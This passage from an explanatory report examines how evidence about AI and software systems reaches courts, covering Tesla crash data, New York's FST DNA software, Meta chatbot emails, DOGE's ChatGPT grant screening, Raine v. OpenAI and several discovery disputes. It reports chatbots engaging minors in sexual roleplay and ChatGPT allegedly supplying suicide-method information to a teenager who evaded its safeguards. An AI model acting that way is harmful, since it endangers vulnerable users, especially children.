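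In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told the Post that the dispute over the data had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict", so both the 33% and the award may partly reflect how Tesla behaved after the crash, as well as Autopilot's part in it.

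Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and several outside groups filed briefs supporting the company in July. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law group that promotes free enterprise, argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages here because Tesla met industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse and was not mainly at fault. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, a cap of roughly $130 million. The appeal was still pending after those filings (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The court could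 overturn the award without changing what the data showed about the crash.

Other plaintiffs may find this hard to repeat. The police happened to keep the computers for five years. The families also turned down a confidential settlement, while Tesla had settled at least four other cases before trial. Greentheonly told the Post that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, so he could not extract the file from a car that crashed today.

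### The source code of New York's DNA software

Unlike the snapshot, which recorded one crash, source code can show how a program treats every case, including cases in which nobody suspected a fault. The New York City medical examiner's lab developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people, such as a swab from a gun that several people have handled. The lab used FST in more than 1,300 criminal cases from 2011.

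FST's answer was a likelihood ratio (LR), which compares two explanations of the sample:

LR = P(DNA result if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA result if an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio above 1 favors the prosecution, and a ratio below 1 favors the defense. The program calculated a ratio for each tested location on the DNA and multiplied the ratios. Suppose three locations give 20, 10 and 0.05. The product is 10, which is weak evidence against the suspect. If the program leaves out the third location, the product becomes 200. Leaving out a location with a ratio above 1 would instead help the suspect.

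For more than five years, defense teams asked for an expert review of FST's code without success. The company behind a rival program, TrueAllele, has resisted similar requests. In 2016, in a federal gun case against Kevin Johnson, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the lab to let the defense examine FST's code under a protective order. Nathaniel Adams, the defense's software expert, found that the program dropped some data from its calculations in a way its documentation did not reveal. An analyst using FST would not necessarily have known.

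The protective order at first kept the code secret. ProPublica asked Caproni to lift it, and she did in October 2017. ProPublica then put the code online, which allowed researchers to measure the effect. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers*, ran the lab's own validation samples through the program. The hidden function dropped data in 104 of 439 samples (23.7%). For people whose DNA was not in the sample, it tended to push the result towards wrongly including them.

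This is about as strong as evidence about software gets, because anyone can run the code and check what it does. The lab defended its work, and the audit did not show that a wrong result had led to anyone's conviction. To find that out, someone would have to rerun the samples from real cases with and without the hidden function, then assess how much the DNA had mattered to each verdict. The lab had switched to another program by the time the code became public.

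### New Mexico v. Meta: internal emails and tests

Internal messages can reveal what a company's staff knew about a product before they released it. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the harm that Facebook and Instagram allegedly did to children. The case was about recommendation algorithms and other design features, and Torrez sought records on AI chatbots only late in the case. In October 2025, Meta objected that chatbots were irrelevant and that the request was "entirely infeasible" with two months left for gathering facts and four months until trial. The court sided with Torrez at a hearing on November 7, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025).

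Reporters had already exposed problems with Meta's chatbots. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found that the chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay and that some were sexualized underage characters. In August Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta said that this part of the guidelines was an error and that it was changing its policies.

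LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* describes internal emails and messages that the state filed in January 2026, written around the time Meta released the chatbots in early 2024. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not consider it "advisable or defensible" to let adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to block them. In March 2024 two employees discussed work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be able to use. One of them wrote that safety staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls but that the AI team's leaders had refused, citing a decision by the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" sexual interactions with teenagers.

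These messages make it harder to treat the guidelines as an oversight. Senior people had raised the subject more than a year before Reuters reported on it, and some had lost the argument. The evidence on Zuckerberg is weaker because the filing included nothing he wrote, and other people's accounts of his views are mixed. According to one message, he wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. According to a meeting summary, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of "cherry-picking" and pointed to the first message. Only Meta and the state have seen the complete correspondence, which would show whether he is right.

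The figure that drew the most attention was from Meta's own tests of an unreleased chatbot product, in which the chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Axios reported on the tests in February in *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). Damon McCoy, a New York University computer scientist and expert witness in the case, cited the results. Meta said it decided not to launch the product because of what the tests found.

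Meta's reply is fair for this product. "Up to" also means 67% was the worst result, not the average. Testers in such exercises usually try to provoke violations, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations would go wrong. No child outside the company had used the product, so the figure is evidence about Meta's testing more than about a failure in use. Results from equivalent tests of the chatbots teenagers were using from 2024 would have been far more informative.

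The chatbot records seem to have had little influence on the verdict. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. The jury had to decide how many people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The judge then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether the platforms were a public nuisance. His August ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), includes a finding on sexualized use of chatbots that is only two sentences long. The finding cites testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse the chatbots, but not the emails or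 the tests.

The judge nevertheless ordered Meta to stop children in New Mexico from having "romantic or sexualized interactions" with its chatbots, according to KSL NewsRadio. Meta has pledged to appeal, DW reported. The week before the emails came out, the company had removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it could build a new version.

### The humanities grants: prompts and answers

Meta's emails came from a developer, but the plaintiffs in the next case needed nothing from the developer because the deployer had kept its chatbot prompts and the responses. In early April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The recipients got nearly identical notices. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), two other scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several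 grantees sued.

Lawyers for the three associations questioned the officials under oath in January 2026. On March 6 the associations filed the transcripts and other documents, which showed that the government had used ChatGPT to help choose the grants, according to ACLS (2026). Judge Colleen McMahon ruled two months later. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs the process from the emails, spreadsheets and testimony.

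President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each grant made under President Biden as having a high, medium, low or not applicable connection to DEI and related subjects. On March 12, 2025, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties and had no experience administering grants or judging work in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and made a list of what he called the "Craziest Grants".

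Fox then turned to grants the staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, all in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it.

The wording made a yes likely, since almost any study of people relates to diversity in some way. ChatGPT flagged a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses because it would improve understanding of Jewish thought. It also flagged a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes. Its reason for flagging the plastics history only restated the project's description and added the tag "#DEI".

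A person who opened the applications could have caught such mistakes, but Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox did not read them. They looked at the description, the size of the grant and the amount left to pay. *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the ruling, quotes McMahon's finding that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" of any meaningful review of ChatGPT's reasons. She noted that there was not one example of a person reading a reason, disagreeing with it and acting differently.

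The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, had the legal power to cancel the grants but did not check DOGE's selections either. He told Fox in writing that "it's your decision" which projects to stop funding. McDonald later testified that he had not known DOGE used ChatGPT to pick the grants and would have kept those related to the Holocaust, according to NextShark's *DOGE’s ChatGPT-driven grant cuts put Asian American history at risk*.

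The government argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's orders, and suggested that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected both arguments and ruled on May 7, 2026 that the cancellations had violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She also permanently barred the government from enforcing them, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

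McMahon decided the case without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the important facts, many of which came from the officials' own testimony. These facts are stronger evidence of how people used ChatGPT than a complaint or a leaked document, but they are thin evidence of how well it performed. The plastics answer is plainly wrong, but nobody can calculate an error rate for an undefined category. It is also unclear how many grants would have survived without ChatGPT. DOGE's first spreadsheet flagged 1,057 grants, and within two weeks Fox and Cavanaugh had added hundreds more that they considered related to DEI or "wasteful", as TribLive reported.

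The government did not at first hand over certain materials, including some that reflected the use of ChatGPT. McMahon wrote that these materials, once produced, confirmed that the government had made "misrepresentations" to the court and had not searched for records in good faith. Fox had saved the descriptions and answers in a spreadsheet. If he had kept only a list of grants to cancel, the plaintiffs might have learned of the chatbot only by asking him the right question under oath.

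### Raine v. OpenAI: chat logs the family already had

In a few cases the plaintiffs already have the most important record before they sue. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court that August.

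Their complaint quotes the conversations at length. It alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods of suicide, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a note. These allegations rest on a word-for-word record made at the time, which both sides can check, although the family's lawyers chose which passages to quote.

The phone could not show what happened inside OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued. Only OpenAI can supply evidence of whether any employee saw the flags and why the software did not end the conversations. It also holds the results of its safety tests on GPT-4o, the model Adam used. In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm. The company's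 published rules can show that the wording changed, but proving the motive would require internal documents.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer, filed in November 2025. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT by getting around its safeguards, and that OpenAI's terms barred anyone under 18 from using it without a parent's consent. It said that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that the full conversations showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. No judge or jury had yet decided which side was right.

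The 100 referrals are consistent with the passages in the complaint, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and give harmful advice in the next. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Someone who read the transcripts in order could see how ChatGPT's answers changed over the months and what Adam did to get around the safeguards. The transcripts would be less helpful in answering the hardest question in the case, whether he would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently.

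### From event to disclosure

The delays in the five cases ranged from a few months to more than six years.

| Case | What happened | When the plaintiffs or defense got the key record | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides v. Tesla | Crash, April 2019 | October 2024, after 5½ years | Trial in mid-2025, after about 6 years |
| FST | In use from 2011 | 2016, after about 5 years | October 2017, after about 6 years |
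| New Mexico v. Meta | Emails, early 2024 | After the November 2025 hearing, nearly 2 years later | January 2026, after about 2 years |
| Humanities grants | ChatGPT review, March 2025 | By early 2026, within about a year | March 2026, after about a year |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Death, April 2025 | Soon afterwards, on his phone | August 2025, after about 4 months |

The Raines moved fastest because they already had the chats. The humanities grantees knew at once that they had lost their funding and who had cut it, and they could question the officials directly. Criminal defendants knew that FST existed but could not examine how it worked. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* asked for a file that only Tesla could confirm existed, and Tesla said it did not have the file.

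A five-year delay matters more for software than for most products. By 2024 Tesla had changed Autopilot many times, so the snapshot was evidence about a version that few drivers still used. This makes no difference when compensating a victim, but a regulator that wanted to prevent the next crash would have needed the snapshot in 2019.

The typical delay is probably longer than these five cases suggest, because the table can include only cases whose records have come out. If the Highway Patrol had thrown away the two computers, the plaintiffs would have gone to trial without the snapshot, and the public might still believe it did not exist.

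## How evidence about AI is kept out of court and out of public view

Meta's chatbot records and the source code of New York's DNA software were disclosed because judges ordered it. To get such an order in a federal civil case, a claimant must first show that the material is relevant. The judge then weighs its likely value against the cost of producing it. Both are hard to assess when only the other side has examined the software.

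Suppose an insurer stops paying for a patient's nursing care, and the patient suspects that software made the decision. To get the insurer's internal messages, the patient must give the judge some reason to believe that the software did more than advise, but the best evidence for that is probably in the messages. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) calls this a "Catch-22". It uses the phrase "privatization of proof" for cases in which a private company controls the evidence and can demand a justification that nobody can give without that evidence.

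They found their cases through a legal casebook, news coverage, search tools and their own knowledge. The cases show how the circle works but not how often it defeats a valid claim. Some claimants have broken the circle with evidence from outside the company.

### Published methods and the developer's own studies

TrueAllele, a program from Cybergenetics, interprets mixed DNA samples, as New York's FST did. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court reversed an order to give the defense TrueAllele's source code. The defense's expert had described the program's method in her declaration, and patents and articles explained it further, which the judges thought undercut her need for the code. But a program can contain mistakes even when the method it applies is sound.

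A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* (2021), partly because an audit had found the hidden function in FST. The court also considered that Cybergenetics or law enforcement bodies had conducted 35 of TrueAllele's 36 validation studies, and that the program's creator, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed papers. The version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state cited. The *Chubbs* court had accepted similar evidence, although Perlin had a financial interest in the program and testified for the prosecution.

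A developer's study can still be right, and tests on samples with known contributors may estimate an error rate better than reading code does. But these tests can miss a fault that affects only unusual samples, and in a real case nobody knows the true answer to check the result against.

Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele cases in which the two sides fought over the source code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. Courts refused in 16 of the 17 cases where they asked whether scientists generally accepted the method, and in 3 of the 4 where they applied the *Daubert* standard, which also considers testing and error rates. Virginia courts, which use a hybrid standard, refused in 2 of 3. Cen and colleagues conclude that the choice of standard makes little difference, but there are too few *Daubert* cases to tell.

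Later courts also relied on earlier rulings, so the 21 refusals are not independent judgments. The *Pickett* court called the accumulated rulings a "house of cards". The three orders for disclosure are among the more recent decisions, and in each case the defense could point to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software. Defendants may therefore do better in future than the overall count suggests.

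### What Eric Loomis could see

*State v. Loomis* concerned COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica analyzed. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores, among other factors, when ruling out probation and sentencing him to six years in prison.

Loomis could see his scores, the 21 facts about his criminal history that went into them, his answers to a questionnaire, and the developer's public guide for practitioners. He could not see how the program weighted and combined the facts and answers, or which population it compared him with. He could therefore correct a false input, such as someone else's arrest on his record, but could not check whether the program gave too much weight to a true one.

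The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this satisfied his right to due process. It relied partly on a validation study from New York, though it acknowledged that nobody had completed one for Wisconsin. It also required future COMPAS scores to come with a written warning telling judges that the developer had kept the weights secret and that the scores rested on data about groups. The warning may make judges more cautious, but it does not help a defendant show that a particular score is wrong.

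### When a company says that a person decided

Companies and agencies also argue that their software only assists a person, so how it works matters little. Canadian immigration officials made this argument about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays visa applicants' details and offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the court accepted the argument and ordered no disclosure. Officials had already deleted the spreadsheets, as they did every day.

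In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, allege that State Farm's software for routing insurance claims and detecting fraud led to closer scrutiny of Black customers. In a 2021 survey of about 800 policyholders, Black customers were 39% more likely to have to submit extra paperwork. To bring a class action, Huskey and Wynn need to identify a common practice that affected the class members. State Farm says that employees use their own judgment on each claim. If the court agrees, customers may have to sue one by one.

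The judge limited the first phase of discovery to identifying State Farm's tools. That phase produced about 14,700 pages and confirmed that the company had nearly two dozen tools. When the plaintiffs asked whether the tools used predictive modeling or could detect bias, State Farm's lawyers objected that this was outside the phase's scope. The company then asked to go straight to the decision on whether the plaintiffs could sue as a class, arguing that the evidence so far showed they could not. In June 2025 the court refused and ordered a second phase.

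Starting with a list was sensible, since many of the tools may be irrelevant. State Farm also has a point that a racial gap in the overall figures would not show whether software or employees caused it. To separate the two, the plaintiffs need the records they want in the second phase, which show what each tool recommended on each claim and what the employee then did.

### The discovery order in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

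UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, makes a similar argument about nH Predict, a program its subsidiary naviHealth uses in managing patients' care after they leave the hospital. Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the program to cut off payment for nursing care. They say managers set targets to keep stays within 1% of the length it predicted. Cen and colleagues repeat the complaint's 90% error rate as fact, but it is an allegation based on appeals, and no court has tested it.

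UnitedHealth Group says the program is only a guide. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that care coordinators may approve care but not deny it, and that a physician reviews every case that could end in a denial.

Federal Medicare law blocked several of the plaintiffs' claims, but their contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The company then tried to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the program had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. She ruled on most of the remaining requests in the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 9, 2026).

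| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What the judge refused |
|---|---|---|
| The program | Documents on how it works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions | Source code, rules, and the data and medical guidelines behind it |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of those who recommend care after a hospital stay | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
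| Money | Savings it expected on such care from buying naviHealth | Company-wide revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government investigations of AI in decisions about such care | Internal investigations |
| Oversight | Records and members of its AI Review Board | Nothing |

Some accounts overstate what the plaintiffs won. *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026), a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, describes the request about the program's development as granted in full, although the order excludes the source code. Cen and colleagues write that only the code, data, rules and guidelines were refused.

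Elkins denied the request for the code and data because she did not consider them relevant to a breach of contract. UnitedHealth would have broken its promise if physicians did not make the decisions, however accurate nH Predict was. Emails, targets and staff records are better evidence of who made the decisions than code is. But the case could end without any outsider measuring the program's accuracy, unless the Review Board's records include such tests.

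The judge also let the plaintiffs seek records going back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict. She cited a Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and the program. That finding does not prove that the software caused the increase, but it gave the plaintiffs outside evidence to support their request for internal records. The FST audit had served the same purpose in *Pickett*.

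UnitedHealth has been slow to hand over the documents. Hilton (2026) reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* that the company had reviewed more than 40,000 documents and produced over 60,000 pages, but needed another month for records going back nearly nine years. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted it a further extension (*Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026).

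The two sides then disagreed over the bids that UnitedHealth submits to Medicare to set its prices. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs say the company would respond to a request for the bids only if they accepted a defense it had raised late. The defense invokes a doctrine that can block claims over prices filed with a regulator. On September 1 Elkins allowed the defense and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The original deadline was May 15.

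### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Disclosing even relevant material can be harmful. A trade secret loses its value once competitors learn it, and a court cannot undo that. Houston's school district used scores from EVAAS, a SAS Institute program, when deciding whether to dismiss teachers. SAS would not show the source code even to the district. The teachers' expert saw part of it under a protective order but could not reproduce the scores, because each teacher's score depended on data about all the others.

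In 2017 the judge declined to order further disclosure. If secret algorithms deny people due process, the judge wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district later settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify. That remedy works well when an agency can stop using a program, but it would not help a patient who has to prove that software caused a past denial.

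Some courts have ordered more disclosure. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with developmental disabilities challenged a tool that Idaho used to set their care budgets. The state had to produce the tool's training data and weights, as well as each person's inputs and results. The plaintiffs also asked for tests of accuracy and bias, but the state had never run any.

A company that has tested its AI system may claim that the tests are legally privileged. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over software that screens job applicants, Workday withheld its internal bias audits because its lawyers had directed them. The court asked for further arguments on the privilege claim. Privilege exists so that companies can get candid legal advice, but if it covers most testing, a company can keep unfavorable results from the people its software harmed.

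*The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*, a copyright suit filed in December 2023, shows why disclosure can also worry people outside the case. The newspaper wants ChatGPT's conversation logs to find out how often the chatbot reproduces its articles. OpenAI objected that handing them over would violate its users' privacy. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The parties later agreed to end most of that duty from September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved. In December 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymized logs.

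OpenAI's objection has some merit. The users were not parties to the suit and never agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read their chats. Removing names may not protect them if they typed other identifying details. OpenAI has used people's chats to train its models, which weakens its position, but permission to train on a chat does not extend to giving it to an opponent in court. A limited, anonymized sample seems a reasonable compromise if it is large enough to measure copying and the court restricts who can read it.

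Discovery in the same case was burdensome for both sides. OpenAI let the newspapers search its training data only on two virtual machines that it controlled. After they had spent more than 150 hours searching, one machine lost their programs and results. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements, by OpenAI's count.

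UnitedHealth accused the *Lokken* plaintiffs of a "fishing expedition", and Elkins partly agreed, since she refused some of their requests. The plaintiffs also wanted the names of everyone involved in ending patients' coverage, which UnitedHealth said would mean thousands of people. As a compromise, Elkins ordered the company to identify those involved in the cases of 300 patients.

### How evidence stays hidden after a company produces it

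A protective order can resolve a dispute over secrecy, but strict terms can make the evidence almost useless. Cybergenetics offered to let Pickett's experts read TrueAllele's code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, without electronic devices and taking only handwritten notes. It also demanded an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach and $3 million in insurance. The New Jersey court found that these conditions would prevent a meaningful review.

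Even when a protective order has reasonable terms, an expert who finds a fault usually cannot tell defendants in other cases about it. One such order kept FST's code secret until the judge lifted it. Protective orders also commonly require the parties to return or destroy confidential material when the case ends.

A court can also seal such material when a party files it. In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota kept 39 filings and attachments in *Lokken* under seal at the joint request of both sides. Some of the documents may contain patients' medical details, which could justify sealing them. In February 2026 the parties filed another request, the *Joint Motion to Continue Sealing* (2026), for exhibits from their discovery dispute. When both sides agree to sealing, no one in the case has an interest in arguing for publication unless a reporter or other outsider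 steps in.

A judge can refuse a request to keep exhibits sealed. *In re Upstart Holdings, Inc. Securities Litigation*, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, is a suit over a company that uses AI in lending. A firm outside the case wanted several exhibits to stay sealed. The firm and one of the defendants had marked them confidential under a protective order. Judge Algenon Marbley denied the request.

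A settlement usually stops further disclosure. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud without human review. Suits against officials and contractors ended in settlements, one for $20 million, before the plaintiffs got full access to the system. The best measure of MiDAS's errors came from the state's auditor, who reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud.

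A confidential settlement, like the one the *Benavides* families turned down, can also bar the parties from discussing what they have already learned.

Many contracts with customers and employees contain arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. Arbitration has no public docket, and the parties often get less discovery. Companies also arbitrate disputes with each other and with former staff. UnitedHealth sued two former executives, alleging that they had used its technology to start a company with an AI chatbot. The suit was dismissed after arbitration, according to HealthExec's *Lawsuit over theft of UnitedHealth's trade secrets settled out of court*. A public trial might have revealed how the chatbot was built and whether the accusation was true.

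### Seven kinds of access

Disputes over AI evidence often focus on source code or training data. Cen and colleagues list seven things that a developer or deployer usually has and a claimant lacks.

| Kind of access | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model itself, or the ability to run test cases through it | Loomis could not try hypothetical defendants in COMPAS |
| Data | Data for training and testing | The newspapers could search OpenAI's training data only on its terms |
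| Documentation | Design decisions and internal reports | Records of UnitedHealth's AI Review Board |
| Logs | Records of what the system did in use | ChatGPT conversations |
| Expertise | People who can test the system and explain the results | A judge barred the plaintiffs' MiDAS expert because they had broken disclosure rules |
| Computing power | Enough machines to run the tests | The newspapers relied on machines that OpenAI provided |
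| Infrastructure | Tools for running and analyzing the system | The newspapers lost work stored on OpenAI's machine |

The paper argues that one kind of access can often replace another. A claimant who cannot see a model's code may learn enough by running thousands of test cases through the model, with enough computing power. A company may prefer this because its code stays secret. In the New York Times case, the parties agreed to search the training data for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles, so the newspapers did not need a copy of the data. The search will miss articles that other sites paraphrased, but it should find many direct copies.

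Code and training data cannot always substitute for data on the people a system scored. The Houston expert had part of the code but lacked the data on other teachers, which more code would not have supplied. Workday offered the data used to train one of its models on job skills, but to measure discrimination, the plaintiffs need to know who applied, what scores they got and who advanced. Workday says those records belong to the employers that use its software. The employers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, whose servers hold the data.

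### A three-part test, applied to *Lokken*

Cen and colleagues propose a test that judges could use within existing rules. The judge first compares the evidence each side has. The claimant's request for the company's evidence fails if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company holds.

The judge then works out a baseline, which is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the facts behind the legal claim. In a hiring case, this might mean running test applications through the software, learning how the employer uses it and seeing a sample of real applications. A request for other material passes if it offers at least as much benefit for its risk as the baseline:

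requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk

Finally, the company can propose a substitute, such as review by a neutral expert or in a secure room. It could even let the jury assume that the withheld evidence is unfavorable. The substitute must be as useful as the withheld evidence for proving the claim and must not lower the ratio of benefit to risk.

If the documents that Elkins ordered are enough to prove that physicians did not really make the decisions, the plaintiffs do not get nH Predict's source code under this test. If the documents are inconclusive, she would have to guess whether the plaintiffs could prove their case with everything UnitedHealth has. The test is still partly circular in that case, because neither she nor the plaintiffs have seen everything UnitedHealth has.

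If the request passed this step, a sensible baseline would be a sample of patients, listing each one's prediction from the program, the date payment stopped and the physician's notes. Suppose the judge scores this sample at 10 for benefit and 2 for risk, a ratio of 5. The code might score 4 for benefit, because it shows little about what physicians did, and 8 for risk. Its ratio would be 0.5, so the request would fail.

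These numbers are invented, and a real judge would struggle to find better ones, because UnitedHealth knows the most about the risk and has an incentive to exaggerate it. Benefit is defined as what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access independently. That makes little sense for records of past predictions, which the plaintiffs could not recreate at any price. The definition could also give a high score to something that is expensive to rebuild but proves nothing.

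The order of the steps is also a problem, because the company proposes safeguards only in the last step, which a failed request never reaches. If a single expert read the code in a secure room, the risk might fall from 8 to 0.8. The ratio would then be 5, and the request would pass. The plaintiffs could avoid the problem by including the secure room in their original request.

The test is still useful because it directs attention to the patient sample, which would be better evidence than the code and easier to protect. But the test governs only what the plaintiffs may see. If UnitedHealth handed over the sample under a protective order, other patients and their doctors would still not learn how often physicians had overruled the program.

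## Studies that count court opinions, incidents and company filings

In four studies from the second half of 2026, researchers collected hundreds or thousands of records and sorted them by subject to find out which kinds of failure usually leave a record. The studies covered court opinions, company filings, reports about AI agents and incidents involving children.

### Which disputes produce a court opinion

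Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, searched GovInfo, the US government's online document collection, for federal court opinions (judges' written explanations of their rulings) with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages. They found 727. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 from 2006 to 2026. The team developed its categories on small batches of opinions and had a language model, GPT-5, sort the rest. The topics GPT-5 assigned closely matched those that human annotators chose for a sample of 50.

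| Subject | Opinions | Share of 559 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in the court process itself | 217 | 38.8% |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 | 6.8% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 | 3.9% |
| Competition | 18 | 3.2% |

Most opinions in the largest group concern people who submitted AI-generated documents to a court. In 57 of the 135 intellectual property opinions, one owner of an AI system sued another. The number of AI-related opinions has more than doubled since 2023, but given these subjects, the increase is weak evidence that AI is injuring more people.

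Yu and colleagues compared these subjects with the AI Incident Database as it stood in March 2026. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up 14.9% of incidents (147), compared with 3.9% of opinions. System failures and limitations made up 26.4% of incidents (261) and had no matching category among the opinions. Intellectual property made up 24.2% of opinions but almost no incidents.

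Discrimination makes up a smaller share of court opinions than of incidents, partly because the opinion total includes hundreds of opinions about patents and AI-written filings. Without those two groups, 207 opinions remain, and 10.6% of them concern discrimination. System failures have no matching court category, and removing them from the incident total raises discrimination's share of incidents to about 20%. Discrimination is less common among the opinions with or without these exclusions, but the size of the gap depends on which categories are counted.

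The category for system failures is missing partly because the incident database sorts events by what went wrong, while courts deal with legal claims. Someone injured by a self-driving car would sue for negligence or over a defective product, and the opinion would probably be classified as harmful conduct. Judges therefore do hear about system failures, but the study can't show how often. Also, only one researcher matched the two sets of categories, and no one else checked the result.

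The law also keeps some harms out of court. Negligence claims typically require actual harm, so a pedestrian narrowly missed by a robotaxi usually has no case. People who claim that a government algorithm violated their constitutional right to equal protection must show that the discrimination was intentional, which is hard when nobody can explain the algorithm's output. Yu and colleagues describe a similar obstacle under Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, but that law also allows claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect.

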